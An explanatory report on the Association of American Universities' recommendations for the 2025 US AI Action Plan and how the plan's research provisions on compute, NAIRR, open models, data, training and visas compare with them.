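# The Association of American Universities and the research provisions of the 2025 US AI Action Plan

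## What is the AAU, and how was the AI Action Plan made?

The Association of American Universities (AAU) is a membership body for leading research universities in the United States and Canada. In March 2025 it sent the White House its recommendations for a national strategy on artificial intelligence. The Trump administration published that strategy on 23 July 2025 as *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Much of the plan concerns industry, data centres and trade, but its provisions on university research cover computing power for academics, scientific data, openly released AI models and training.

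### The association and its members' money

Fourteen universities that granted PhDs founded the Association of American Universities in February 1900, at a two-day conference in Chicago. Universities can join only by invitation, which the AAU bases on research and educational criteria. It had 71 members in 2025, 69 in the United States and two in Canada (McGill and Toronto). Georgetown University and the University of Alabama at Birmingham joined in October 2026, bringing the total to 73 (Greenberg, 2026, *2 New Members Join Association of American Universities*).

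According to the Association of American Universities' *AAU2025* (2025), the association's American members make up 3% of the country's four-year universities but award half of its research doctorates in science and engineering, and 59% of those in mathematics and computer science. They also win most of the federal research money that agencies award by choosing among competing proposals. The AAU puts their share at more than 60%, a figure repeated in George Washington University's *GW Joins Association of American Universities*.

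In 2023 the American members spent $38.23 billion of federal money on research and development. It came from these parts of the government:

| Federal source | Spending by American AAU members, 2023 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services, including the National Institutes of Health | $22.16 billion | 58% |
| Department of Defense | $5.85 billion | 15% |
| National Science Foundation | $4.09 billion | 11% |
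| Department of Energy | $1.79 billion | 5% |
| NASA | $1.64 billion | 4% |
| Department of Agriculture | $0.65 billion | 2% |
| Other departments and agencies | $2.04 billion | 5% |

The universities put $15.1 billion of their own into research that year, so they could not easily make good a large federal cut.

Three of these funders matter most for AI policy and science. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) pay for medical research. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds basic research in most other fields. The Department of Energy supports physical science and computing, and it oversees the national laboratories, a network of government research centres. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing for a hearing on the plan, notes that three of these laboratories house some of the world's fastest supercomputers: Frontier at Oak Ridge, Aurora at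 Argonne and El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore.

The White House gave most of the plan's research tasks to NSF and the Department of Energy. Together they supply only about 15% of the federal research money that AAU members spend. If funding from the Department of Health and Human Services fell by a tenth, the members would lose $2.2 billion, more than half of what they get from NSF. A university could therefore gain research money from the AI plan and still end up with much less overall.

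The AAU's submission on the AI plan, *Comments in response to 90 FR 9088, Request for Information* (Hourihan, 2025), is a fair example of how it lobbies. Matt Hourihan, its associate vice president for government relations and public policy, signed the document. It drew on discussions with the members' senior research officers and endorsed a separate submission by the Energy Sciences Coalition about the Department of Energy. The association also issues public statements and appeals to Congress when it objects to White House proposals.

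Its members also lobby on their own. *Research Universities Spend Less in Q3 Lobbying Congress* (Moody, 2026) puts their federal lobbying at just under $8 million in the second quarter of 2026 and nearly $7 million in the third. The true third-quarter total is probably higher, because some universities had missed the filing deadline. Johns Hopkins and Yale spent the most among AAU members, at $340,000 each. Johns Hopkins lobbied on student loans, accreditation, health care, research funding and immigration, among other things, which suggests that AI policy has to compete with many other issues for a university lobbyist's time.

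### From executive order to action plan

The plan began with the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which President Trump signed on 23 January, three days after he took office and revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. The new order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It required the president's science and technology assistant, his special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, and his national security adviser to submit an action plan for this policy within 180 days. The order refers to universities only in passing, when its opening section attributes part of the country's lead in AI to "world-class research institutions".

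The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science and coordinated the plan, then had a federal computing-research office known as NITRD ask for public comments. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025, 90 FR 9088) appeared on 6 February. Anyone could submit one response of up to 15 pages by 15 March. The notice listed about twenty possible topics, including chips, energy use and export controls. It also listed research and development, open-source development and education, but its stated aims were American dominance and the removal of burdens on private companies. The AAU responded on the last day. It mainly asked for a federal initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI.

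NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, the official page of submissions, contains 10,068 responses, excluding duplicates and submissions that did not address the request. OSTP had promised only to consider the comments, and each respondent had to agree that the government could reuse the text "without attribution". This makes influence hard to establish. Where the plan matches an AAU request, the idea may have come from the AAU, another respondent, or officials who already held it.

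The 180 days ran out on 22 July, and the White House published the plan the next day. David Sacks, the special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, and OSTP had drawn it up, and it contained more than 90 federal actions, according to Good Morning America's *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation, beating China* (2025). The actions fall under three headings, which the White House called pillars:

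- **Accelerate AI Innovation** covers deregulation, the use of AI in business and government, workers' skills, and nearly all the provisions on research.
- **Build American AI Infrastructure** covers data centres, the electricity grid, chip factories and the workforce to build and run them.
- **Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security** covers exports, export controls and national security risks, including biological ones.

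Trump issued three executive orders on the same day. One restricts federal agencies to buying language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, another promotes exports of American AI technology, and the third speeds up permits for large data centres. As the House Science Committee describes them, none of the orders deals with research grants or computing for academics, so the plan's provisions on those subjects had no executive order behind them.

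### What such a plan can do

The White House described the plan's contents as "policy recommendations", in a passage quoted in DLA Piper's *White House unveils US AI Action Plan* (2025). Another law firm, McDermott Will & Schulte, called the plan's goals nonbinding in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025). Nobody can sue to have a recommendation carried out. Even Executive Order 14179, which has more legal force, contains a clause saying that it creates no enforceable rights.

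Still, the heads of federal agencies mostly answer to the president, and he can use a plan of this kind to tell them what he wants. Many of the items name a lead agency, and some agencies moved quickly. In *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone*, Stone, who was then running NSF, welcomed the plan and listed four initiatives that the agency would announce over the following weeks. An agency can do this much with money it already has, if the terms Congress set for that money allow it. Anything larger needs new money, which the president cannot grant.

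Two documents are easy to confuse here. The first is the president's budget request. *The Role of the President in Budget Development* (2025), from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, describes how it is prepared. Each agency drafts its own request under instructions from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. OMB revises the drafts and returns its decisions to the agencies, which may appeal. The president then sends Congress a single budget. The legal deadline is the first Monday in February, but presidents often miss it. Congress may use the request as a starting point or ignore it.

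The other is an appropriation, a law in which Congress grants money to an agency for a purpose. The Constitution allows no money to leave the Treasury without one, and Congress can attach conditions or refuse the money altogether, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Appropriations Process* explains. So the cuts and AI research funding proposed in a budget request take effect only if Congress approves them.

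The president's budget request for fiscal year 2026, which was already before Congress when the plan came out, did not match the administration's stated support for AI research. The Association of American Universities' *AAU Outlines Concerns About Massive Research Cuts in FY26 Presidential Budget Request* protested that the request would cut NSF by 56% and NIH by more than 40%, and asked Congress for a different budget. AI fared better than most fields. *Trump Plan Highlights AI for Science* (Zhang, 2025) found that the request added money for AI in many of NSF's research directorates, which each cover a group of sciences, but cut those directorates by 40% to 75% overall. The administration could truthfully say that it favoured AI research, but a chemist who hoped to use AI might still have found no grant to apply for.

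### AI-enabled science, open models and the shortage of compute

That chemist would be doing AI-enabled science, which means using AI tools to make discoveries in another field, for example by predicting a protein's structure or searching for new materials. Research on AI itself, such as studying why a language model gives a particular answer or looking for a better way to train one, has different needs. The plan has provisions for both, but the AAU cared mainly about AI-enabled science, which involves far more campus departments.

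Both kinds of researcher often depend on open-weight models. An AI model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model responds. When a developer releases them, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it. With a closed model, a user can only send questions to the developer's service and read the replies. In the plan, archived by the policy archive AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House acknowledged that open models are "essential for academic research", since rigorous experiments often require access to the weights and the training data.

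A downloaded model is of little use without compute, the processors and machine time needed to train and run AI. Universities have far less of it than companies do. The largest US commitment to academic computing to date is an NSF facility at the University of Texas at Austin, with a budget of $457 million over ten years. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $410 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone, and forecasts for 2026 approach $785 billion. These figures come from the consultancy BCG, which equated the Texas budget with "a matter of weeks" of spending by one of these companies. BCG's totals for 2025 imply less than two days, on average across the four companies. Their data centres also serve paying customers, so comparing spending overstates the gap in computing for research, but no plausible correction would close it.

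The way companies sell compute makes matters worse. Buyers who want a large amount must often sign a long contract with a big cloud provider, and the White House conceded in the plan that such contracts are "far beyond the budgetary reach of most academics". Universities can buy their own machines, but BCG warns that a $100 million cluster could be obsolete within three years. These obstacles help explain why companies now produce more than 90% of notable AI models, a figure BCG cites from Stanford's AI Index for 2026.

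How much the computing gap hurts universities depends on the research. Hourihan called the gap "massive" but added that many models built for a single scientific discipline may need much less computing than the most advanced commercial ones. If so, universities could do a great deal of AI-enabled science with a moderate amount of shared compute. The gap is a bigger problem for academics who want to train the largest models or study their inner workings.

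The government's main attempt to supply shared compute is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). A 2020 law required the National Science Foundation (NSF) to set up a task force to explore the idea. NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D* announced a pilot, which the agency launched in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies. The pilot largely pools what the partners contribute. Agencies offer time on supercomputers and data from bodies such as NASA. Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and others offer computing, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta offer access to their models.

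Researchers find these resources through one website. According to the National Science Foundation brochure *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, they can use open datasets and open models straight away but have to apply for computing time and some commercial models. Successful applicants pay nothing. UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026), a guide for staff at one AAU member, recommends the pilot for training runs that need hundreds of high-end processors. It also describes small "startup" allocations for testing code before a full application.

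Demand exceeded the pilot's resources from the beginning. When NSF and the Department of Energy announced the first 35 projects in 2024, then-NSF director Sethuraman Panchanathan said reviewers had approved of 50 but the pilot lacked the resources for all of them, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. After two years, the pilot had supported nearly 600 research projects, according to Government Technology's *2 Years Into NAIRR Pilot, Shared Infrastructure Boosts AI Innovation*. That is a respectable number for a pilot, but small for a country whose AAU members alone employ more than 46,000 postdoctoral researchers.

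NSF had planned for the NAIRR pilot to last two years, and the pilot had about six months left when the White House published the AI Action Plan. The CREATE AI Act, a bill to establish NAIRR permanently, passed the House Science Committee in 2024 but did not become law, so its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025.

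## What did the AAU ask for before the plan came out?

In a five-page comment to the White House dated 15 March 2025, the AAU mainly asked for "a focused initiative to accelerate AI for discovery", through which the government would coordinate its investments with those of universities and companies. The detailed requests concern computing, research, data and people, with a short passage on energy.

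Hourihan tailored his requests to the Trump administration, crediting its first term with progress on AI policy and offering its second a path to "U.S. dominance in AI-enabled science". He named no sums of money, which probably made the requests easier for officials to accept, but also means that almost any increase in spending could count as granting them.

### Why universities?

Hourihan argued that universities have experts in every scientific field who can work on that field's biggest problems and adapt AI tools to them. Since universities don't have to make a profit, their researchers can pursue basic science and untested approaches to AI. Universities also train the people whom AI companies hire, hold unique scientific data and produce new companies.

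The argument about data is probably the strongest, because a technology company can hire a university's chemists but can't easily recreate decades of records from a teaching hospital. The claim about basic research is harder to judge. The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents more than 270 North American computing research organisations, supports it in *CRA's Response to the Request for Information* (Aiken, Allen and colleagues, 2025) with a National Research Council chart of university research that preceded commercial products, often by many years. That history is weak evidence of who will build the leading AI models, though. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI identified no notable model from academia in 2024.

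### Shared computing

Hourihan modelled his computing proposal on ARPANET, the government-funded network of the 1960s that linked university computers and led to the internet. The AI version would connect universities with companies' data centres and the Department of Energy's supercomputers.

The analogy is limited because ARPANET connected computers its members already had, whereas universities in 2025 were short of processors. A network can't fix that shortage unless somebody pays for the machine time, and Hourihan did not explain what would persuade companies to offer it at prices academics could afford.

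NAIRR was the nearest thing to such a network. The AAU wanted the president to request more money for NAIRR in his fiscal year 2026 budget, and to support a law authorising the programme, which would outlast a single year's budget. Within weeks of the AAU's comment, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, reintroduced a bill to do this, the CREATE AI Act. CRA warned in *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) that the bill faced new difficulties under the Trump administration.

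The AAU wanted NAIRR to add to existing programmes rather than replace them. It asked for continued or larger funding for the NSF and NIH offices that support smaller, local facilities, and for a large Department of Energy effort to apply its laboratories' computers and expertise to scientific problems. The department's effort was probably FASST (Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology), which Aiken and colleagues wanted the government to fund in full alongside NAIRR.

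The last computing request was for an assessment of what the government already supports and what each discipline still lacks. The assessment would also cover secure systems for sensitive data and machines for experimental hardware research. Hourihan suggested that the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, conduct it. The request was modest but sensible, because fields differ so much in their needs that a single national target for compute would do little to help agencies decide where to spend.

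### Do scientific models need less compute?

The case for organising compute by discipline depends partly on Hourihan's claim that specialised scientific models often need less compute than frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems.

Weather forecasting supports his view. *U-Cast* (2026), which presents an AI forecasting model, lists the computing time needed to train rival models. Mosaic needed eight NVIDIA H100 processors for two days, or 384 processor-hours. ArchesWeatherGen needed the equivalent of 45 days on a single V100, an older chip. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) called for enough capacity to give each researcher 1,000 hours on a machine with four processors. That is 4,000 processor-hours, probably enough to train either weather model about three times, even allowing for differences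 between chips.

But weather is a favourable case, because forecasters have decades of well-organised public data to train on. Training costs like these also usually leave out failed attempts. *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026) examined how to get the lowest error from a fixed compute budget. The best number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and the best amount of training each grow as a power of the budget, with exponents that depend on the model's design. As budgets grew, it was generally better to add training data before making the model bigger. A university can therefore train a competitive weather model cheaply, but a group with more compute can still expect to train a better one.

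The claim is weaker for scientific foundation models. Developers train these on broad data, such as protein sequences or genomes, and then adapt them to many tasks. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a cycle in which larger datasets, larger models and more compute have repeatedly improved neural networks, the type of AI behind these models. The AAU asked the government to fund new foundation models for individual disciplines, so its own research agenda could increase how much compute universities need.

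Academics do publish AI research with little computing power. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that the median accepted paper used four GPUs, the processors that do most AI training. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* cites a 2024 survey in which academic AI researchers could typically use about four GPUs at once, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Four GPUs may still be too few, because people choose projects that fit the machines they have.

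Evidence on the influence of papers is a little more encouraging for universities. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) studied papers from leading language-processing conferences and found that extra compute did not guarantee influence. Only 11.7% of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count used nine or more GPUs. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* did find some advantage from greater compute, but it also found highly cited papers from institutions with less.

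Hourihan's claim seems right for many specialised models but doubtful for the broader ones. A moderately sized NAIRR would probably help AAU scientists more than researchers elsewhere, unless agencies reserved time for other institutions. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that universities in the top US research category, R1, used roughly three-quarters of the computing time on national resources from 2014 to 2023. All of the AAU's American members are in that category.

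### Research, data and people

The AAU asked the White House to build support for AI research at NSF, NIH and the Departments of Energy and Defense. It singled out NSF's AI institutes, university research centres that began under the first Trump administration. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, also wanted to protect them. AAAI's *AI Action Plan RFI Response* (2025) puts the first awards at $140 million for seven institutes, in areas such as precision agriculture.

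Hourihan wanted grants of every size, from those for a single professor to those for large consortia that would build shared platforms for chemical and cellular research. He also wanted agencies to prioritize testing and validating scientific models. This may matter as much as a new supercomputer, because a model that performs well on familiar molecules can fail on new ones, and a laboratory that trusts it may waste months on the wrong experiment.

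The AAU's data requests began with support for the National Secure Data Service project. The service would let approved researchers link sensitive data from different federal agencies for statistical work, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 required NSF to run a demonstration of it. The AAU also asked for common standards on access to anonymised federal data and for platforms that would let researchers use universities' biomedical data at scale. Hourihan asked for research on privacy-preserving AI but did not discuss patients' consent or who would approve access to their records.

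His most original proposal was for "data observatory" teams. Each team would work with university experts to list the data that exists in a discipline, draw up a wish list of missing data, identify what prevents sharing and suggest solutions. The teams would be cheap compared with new computers. But in the March version they would only give advice, so a university or agency that did not want to share its data could ignore them.

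The AAU wanted AI training tailored to each discipline, since a neuroscientist and a roboticist need to know different things about AI. It proposed courses, boot camps, fellowships and scholarships, along with industry placements and apprenticeships to help people move between universities and companies. It also wanted federal statistical agencies to collect data on the AI workforce. Hourihan asked the Departments of State and Homeland Security to process foreign researchers' applications faster and use every visa category as fully as possible. That request would have cost little, but it fit poorly with the administration's wider policy of restricting immigration.

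In a brief passage on energy, Hourihan warned that high energy costs could hold back AI-enabled science, and he encouraged efforts to lower them and make the grid more reliable. His only specific recommendation there was to fund research on more efficient computing.

### Open models, risk and the other academic comments

The AAU made no request about open-weight models, although many of its members' researchers depend on them. It came closest when it included "sharing" in a list of research priorities for scientific models. Stanford University, an AAU member, put open innovation first in its comment. The Stanford scholars argued that public weights let researchers adapt models, reproduce results and look for risks, and they opposed broad restrictions on release. AAAI also asked the government to encourage open-source releases. Hourihan gave no reason for leaving the subject out, but he may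 have thought it belonged to technology policy more than to science funding.

He wrote almost as little about risks from AI. The comment mentions ethical science, privacy and the reliability of scientific models, but not misuse, accidents or the safety of the most capable systems. Other academic groups did raise these subjects:

- Aiken and colleagues proposed testing AI systems in stages before deployment, with each stage more complex than the last, and called for research on safety and on how to interpret models.
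- AAAI wanted more money for the AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, and 10% more staff each year.
- The Stanford scholars recommended reporting of harmful AI incidents and legal protection for outside researchers who test companies' models in good faith.

These groups discussed risk even though the White House's notice had asked for ways to strengthen American dominance and remove burdens on companies. Hourihan, who was answering the same notice, may have judged that discussing risk would not help him.

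COGR, an association of more than 225 research universities and affiliated institutions, was mainly concerned with regulation. In *Request for Information* (2025), COGR's president, Matt Owens, asked agencies to make their rules for AI research consistent and to aim them at specific, identified risks. The AAU did not raise this issue in its comment.

The American Council on Education led a joint letter on behalf of 28 higher-education associations. It focuses on teaching, student support and admissions, and urges the government to preserve existing privacy law for student records. The Association of Public and Land-grant Universities signed it, but the AAU did not. This is not evidence that the AAU disagreed with the letter, which contains almost nothing on research funding or computing for scientists. The AAU may have preferred to focus on the subjects it knew best.

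### The June reply to the Senate

The AAU became more specific when it wrote to Congress. Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, had asked for ideas for a project to make American science ten times faster by 2030. *American Science Acceleration Project (ASAP)*, from Senator Heinrich's office, lists the AAU among the endorsers, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the *Science* editorial *Ten times faster is not 10 times better* (2025), Alondra Nelson found hope in the initiative but warned that acceleration alone would worsen old weaknesses in American innovation.

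The AAU's reply of 30 June, *The American Science Acceleration Project* (Hourihan, 2025), is more cautious than the senators' slogan. Hourihan wrote that AI "may eventually accelerate" discovery and that scientists would have to direct the tools for years to come. He asked Congress to sustain research funding across disciplines while the president was proposing deep cuts. He also put the cost of NAIRR at $440 million a year.

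That figure came from the NAIRR Task Force, which had costed the programme in January 2023. The task force started with one agency's spending on advanced computing from 2016 to 2021 and adjusted it for demand that the agency had been unable to meet. It concluded that serving about 19,000 users properly would have taken more than $1 billion, or some $53,000 each. It then allowed for growth in the number of AI researchers and added the cost of data, software and training. The resulting annual budget was:

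| Purpose | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Computing, data and other resources | $375 million |
| A central body to run NAIRR | $60 million |
| Independent evaluation | $5 million |

Start-up costs would add $10 million in the first year, bringing the total to about $2.6 billion over six years. One year of NAIRR would cost nearly as much as the Texas computing facility's budget for a decade.

By June 2025 the estimate was dated. The task force had measured large projects against GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. At full capacity, NAIRR would let up to 120 teams a year work on problems of that size and serve 75,000 other users. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that the training compute of notable models doubles every five months. At that rate, it grew more than fiftyfold between the task force's report and the AAU's reply. Chips improved too, but by much less. So $440 million a year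 would still pay for much ordinary science, but it would not let academics keep up with the largest companies. Hourihan partly anticipated this problem by urging research into smaller, specialised models that use less energy, which he thought companies might neglect.

He also asked for a new consortium of universities, national laboratories and companies to develop autonomous laboratories, where AI and robots would help scientists design and run experiments remotely and at scale. The March comment had mentioned robotics only in passing. In June, Hourihan called for new funding to solve the technical problems, such as getting AI systems, robots and laboratory instruments to work together. He also renewed the proposal for data teams, now called "data asset" teams, and this time he wanted Congress to give agencies the authority and money to set them up.

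The reply also went further on AI safety, recommending basic research on reliability, explainability and alignment, which means getting AI systems to behave as people intend. Shortly before the plan came out, Hourihan's *Eight Ways Congress Can Help U.S. Researchers Drive AI-Powered Scientific Breakthroughs* described the aim as making AI "safer, more reliable, and explainable". It presented this as a subject for research grants and did not ask for safety tests or other requirements for AI companies.

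## What does the plan promise researchers, and does it match what the AAU asked for?

The White House took up much of what the AAU wanted on federal data and automated laboratories, some of what it wanted on computing and training, and nothing on visas. It attached no money to any of the research provisions. The only one with a schedule calls for federal agencies and researchers to meet at least twice a year to discuss how to evaluate AI models.

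### Research on AI itself

OSTP was to publish a new National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan to guide federal research spending. The White House wanted it to favour fundamental research that might lead to new types of AI, along with work on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), control (keeping an AI system within set limits) and robustness (making a system resist inputs designed to make it fail).

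The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious military research, was to lead a programme on these problems with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. The White House gave mainly military reasons, arguing in the text archived by AGORA that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence and other work "where lives are at stake". The programme could give academics who study AI safety a new source of grants, even though the plan is mostly about removing regulation. Several agencies were also to organise a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for security flaws and other weaknesses.

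Under the plan, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Energy and NSF would support the science of measuring what AI models can do. This science is immature. Zhang reported that OSTP director Michael Kratsios described the state of the art as having a biologist ask a model questions and see what comes back. The Department of Energy and NSF would also invest in testbeds, where researchers could try out AI systems in fields such as farming and health care.

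The White House didn't mention NSF's AI institutes in the plan, though the AAU had singled them out for support. It named NIH only once, as a participant in a possible programme to sequence the genomes of species on federal land. NIH belongs to the department that supplies most of AAU members' federal research money, so the plan offered little to the largest part of their research.

### Open models

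The White House argued that open models help startups avoid depending on one supplier, and help organisations that can't send sensitive data to an outside company. It also thought open American models could become a global standard in research, which would give them strategic value. But it left the decision to release a model entirely to the developer.

The plan offers little practical support for open models. Its only action specifically about adopting them is for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Department of Commerce, to convene meetings on their use by small and medium-sized businesses. The White House had said academics need both the weights and the training data of a model. Developers of open-weight models often keep the training data private, and the plan has no action to change that.

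Even so, *Inside Trump's Ambitious AI Action Plan* (2025), an analysis from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, called the plan's support for open models the strongest federal endorsement of them to date. It matters to universities mainly because the government could have restricted such models. In *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, Caleb Withers recalled that a 2024 federal report had left open the possibility of future restrictions, and he thought the new plan arguably did too.

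### Compute

The most unusual proposal is to improve the financial market for compute. The White House wanted NIST, OSTP and the NAIRR pilot to work with industry on spot and forward markets like those for oil or grain. A researcher could buy a week of processor time at today's price in a spot market, or use a forward market to fix a price now for time they will need in six months. Either would be easier to afford than a long contract with a cloud company.

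Buyers and sellers need a standard unit to trade compute this way, because an hour on an old chip is worth much less than an hour on a new one. NIST specialises in measurement, which may be why the White House included it.

A market like this would help laboratories that have some money but not enough for a long contract, though it would do little for the many academics who have no budget for cloud computing. It might not make compute cheap, since academics would still bid against companies. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS noted that global demand had already driven up its price.

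For those researchers, NAIRR is more important. The White House wanted to bring more of the technology companies' computing, models, data and software into the pilot. It also wanted to lay the foundations for a "lean and sustainable NAIRR operations capability" that could serve more researchers and teachers. It did not define "lean" or endorse the budget the NAIRR Task Force had proposed.

The AAU had asked for a larger budget request and a law to establish NAIRR permanently, but the plan includes neither. It does commit the administration to continuing the programme, which had been uncertain because NAIRR began under President Biden and the pilot was due to end within months. But the programme relies on contributions from companies, which could reduce them if they find more profitable uses for their processors.

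### Automated laboratories and scientific data

Under the plan, NSF, the Department of Energy, NIST and other agencies would invest in automated laboratories that scientists could use over the internet for engineering, materials science, chemistry, biology and neuroscience. Companies, federal agencies or research institutions could build them, in coordination with the national laboratories.

At a Senate hearing in September 2025, published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), Kratsios said an AI system could choose each new version of an experiment and submit it to the laboratory automatically. The White House makes a sound argument for this. If AI produces thousands of promising molecules but a laboratory can test only ten a week, better predictions won't speed up discovery much.

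The White House also wanted long-term agreements with "Focused-Research Organizations", independent teams that each work on a particular scientific problem. These teams could be useful partners for universities but could also compete with them for grants.

The plan's data provisions are more detailed:

- A subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across agencies, was to recommend minimum quality standards for scientific data used to train AI.
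- The White House budget office (OMB) was to issue regulations, which a 2018 law already required, to make it easier to use federal data securely.
- NSF and the Department of Energy were to set up secure computing systems for work on restricted federal data.
- NSF's National Secure Data Service project was to get an online portal for the public and federal agencies.

The plan would also have agencies consider the impact of datasets from an applicant's earlier projects when they review a grant proposal. This could be valuable, because academics are usually rewarded much more for papers than for data. But it would favour established researchers and those whose data isn't confidential.

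Federally funded researchers would also have to disclose the datasets that AI models use in their research, unless the data is proprietary or sensitive. It isn't clear whether "disclose" means naming a dataset or publishing it. Publishing one may take months of cleaning and documentation, and the White House offered no money for that work.

### Training and visas

Under the main provision for training researchers, the Department of Energy would expand hands-on research opportunities at its national laboratories for undergraduates, graduate students, postgraduates and educators. NSF and the Departments of Labor, Education and Commerce would prioritize AI skills in their education and workforce funding.

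Most of the other training provisions are for people outside research, including the electricians and heating and cooling technicians who build data centres. CNAS researcher Sam Howell saw a shift from the Biden administration's focus on the technical skills needed to develop AI towards the skills needed to use it. She thought this made sense because AI had spread so widely. This shift is less helpful to a university that wants fellowships for chemists who work with AI.

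The White House did not mention visas or immigration in the plan. It wanted federal agencies to recruit leading AI researchers, but did not say whether any would come from abroad. At the Senate hearing, Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, asked what the administration was doing to compete for the best researchers. Kratsios replied by describing plans to train Americans in the trades and other fields needed to build AI infrastructure.

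### Duties and conditions for universities

The clearest new duty concerns synthetic DNA. The White House wanted every institution with federal science funding to use only suppliers and synthesis equipment with robust screening. Many laboratories buy DNA by sending a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it to them. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is.

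According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), a 2024 framework already required recipients of federal life-sciences funding to use suppliers that attest to following screening practices. The White House wanted enforcement instead of voluntary attestation. It also asked OSTP to develop a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers, so that someone refused by one supplier can't just go to another. The plan's rule seems a reasonable burden for universities, since screening achieves little if buyers can choose a supplier that doesn't do it.

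Other provisions are harder to interpret. The Departments of Commerce and State were to develop "technology protection measures", including in basic research and higher education, to reduce risks from foreign adversaries. This provision appears in a section about persuading allies to adopt American controls, so it may be aimed partly at foreign universities. The Department of Commerce, OSTP and the National Security Council were also to explore ways to verify the location of advanced AI chips. *Trump AI Action Plan*, published in EDUCAUSE Review by an association for technology in higher education, warned that universities might be concerned by this level of hardware monitoring.

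A university could also lose federal AI-related funding because of its state's laws. Under the plan, OMB was to work with agencies to limit such funding where a state's AI rules might make it less effective, and the White House did not exempt research grants. Twelve AAU members are in California and Colorado, the two states that Senator Ted Cruz named at the hearing when he asked about harmful AI laws. When Senator Gary Peters asked who would decide which laws were acceptable, Kratsios left that decision to the heads of the agencies. The risk to an ordinary research grant is probably small, because state AI laws rarely affect whether an experiment works.

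### The AAU's requests and the plan

The table compares the AAU's main requests with the plan. Most of the requests come from Hourihan's March comment, and two from his June letter to the Senate. "Matched" means the White House proposed roughly the same thing, even if it offered no money.

| AAU request | What the plan contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A focused initiative on AI for discovery | Separate actions, but no single programme | Partly matched |
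| More money for NAIRR and a law to establish it | Company partnerships and "lean" operations | Partly matched |
| Support for smaller, local computing facilities | Nothing | Absent |
| An assessment of each discipline's computing needs | Nothing | Absent |
| Support for AI research at NSF, NIH, Energy and Defense | Priority for fundamental AI research, with almost nothing for NIH | Partly matched |
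| Testing and validation of scientific models | Evaluation research and testbeds for AI in general | Partly matched |
| Research on reliability, explainability and alignment (June) | A DARPA programme on interpretability, control and robustness | Matched |
| Autonomous laboratories (June) | Investment by NSF, Energy and NIST | Matched |
| Support for the National Secure Data Service | An online portal | Matched |
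| Wider, secure access to federal data | OMB regulations and secure computing systems | Matched |
| Platforms for biomedical data | Nothing | Absent |
| "Data observatory" teams | Nothing | Absent |
| AI training for each discipline, with fellowships | Research training at national laboratories | Partly matched |
| Federal data on the AI workforce | Studies of AI's effect on jobs, using existing data | Partly matched |
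| Faster visa processing and full use of visa categories | Nothing | Absent |
| Lower energy costs and research on efficient computing | Measures on power supply and the grid only | Partly matched |
| None | Support for open-weight models | Offered unasked |
| None | A financial market for compute | Offered unasked |
| None | Credit for past datasets in grant reviews | Offered unasked |
| None | Dataset disclosure and DNA screening rules | Offered unasked |

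The White House matched four of the 16 requests, partly matched seven and left out five. The AAU did best where agencies could build on existing projects or laws, and worst on biomedical data and visas, which mattered a great deal to its members.

### Did the AAU cause the matches?

The matches don't show that the AAU influenced the plan, because many others wanted the same things. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, found that the plan incorporated many recommendations from the public comments. Stanford HAI (2025) had made open innovation and scientific innovation the first two priorities in its comment. The joint letter from higher-education associations, which EDUCAUSE (2025) also signed, had asked for help with workforce development. Aiken and colleagues had wanted full funding for NAIRR.

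Other groups could claim credit just as easily. The Partnership for AI Infrastructure, a coalition of technology companies, told the Senate Commerce Committee that its own submission had called for investment in AI infrastructure, partnerships with industry and talent development, and that the plan "incorporated these concepts". Senator Todd Young pointed out that the plan's proposal for automated laboratories matched a recommendation from the national commission on biotechnology that he chaired.

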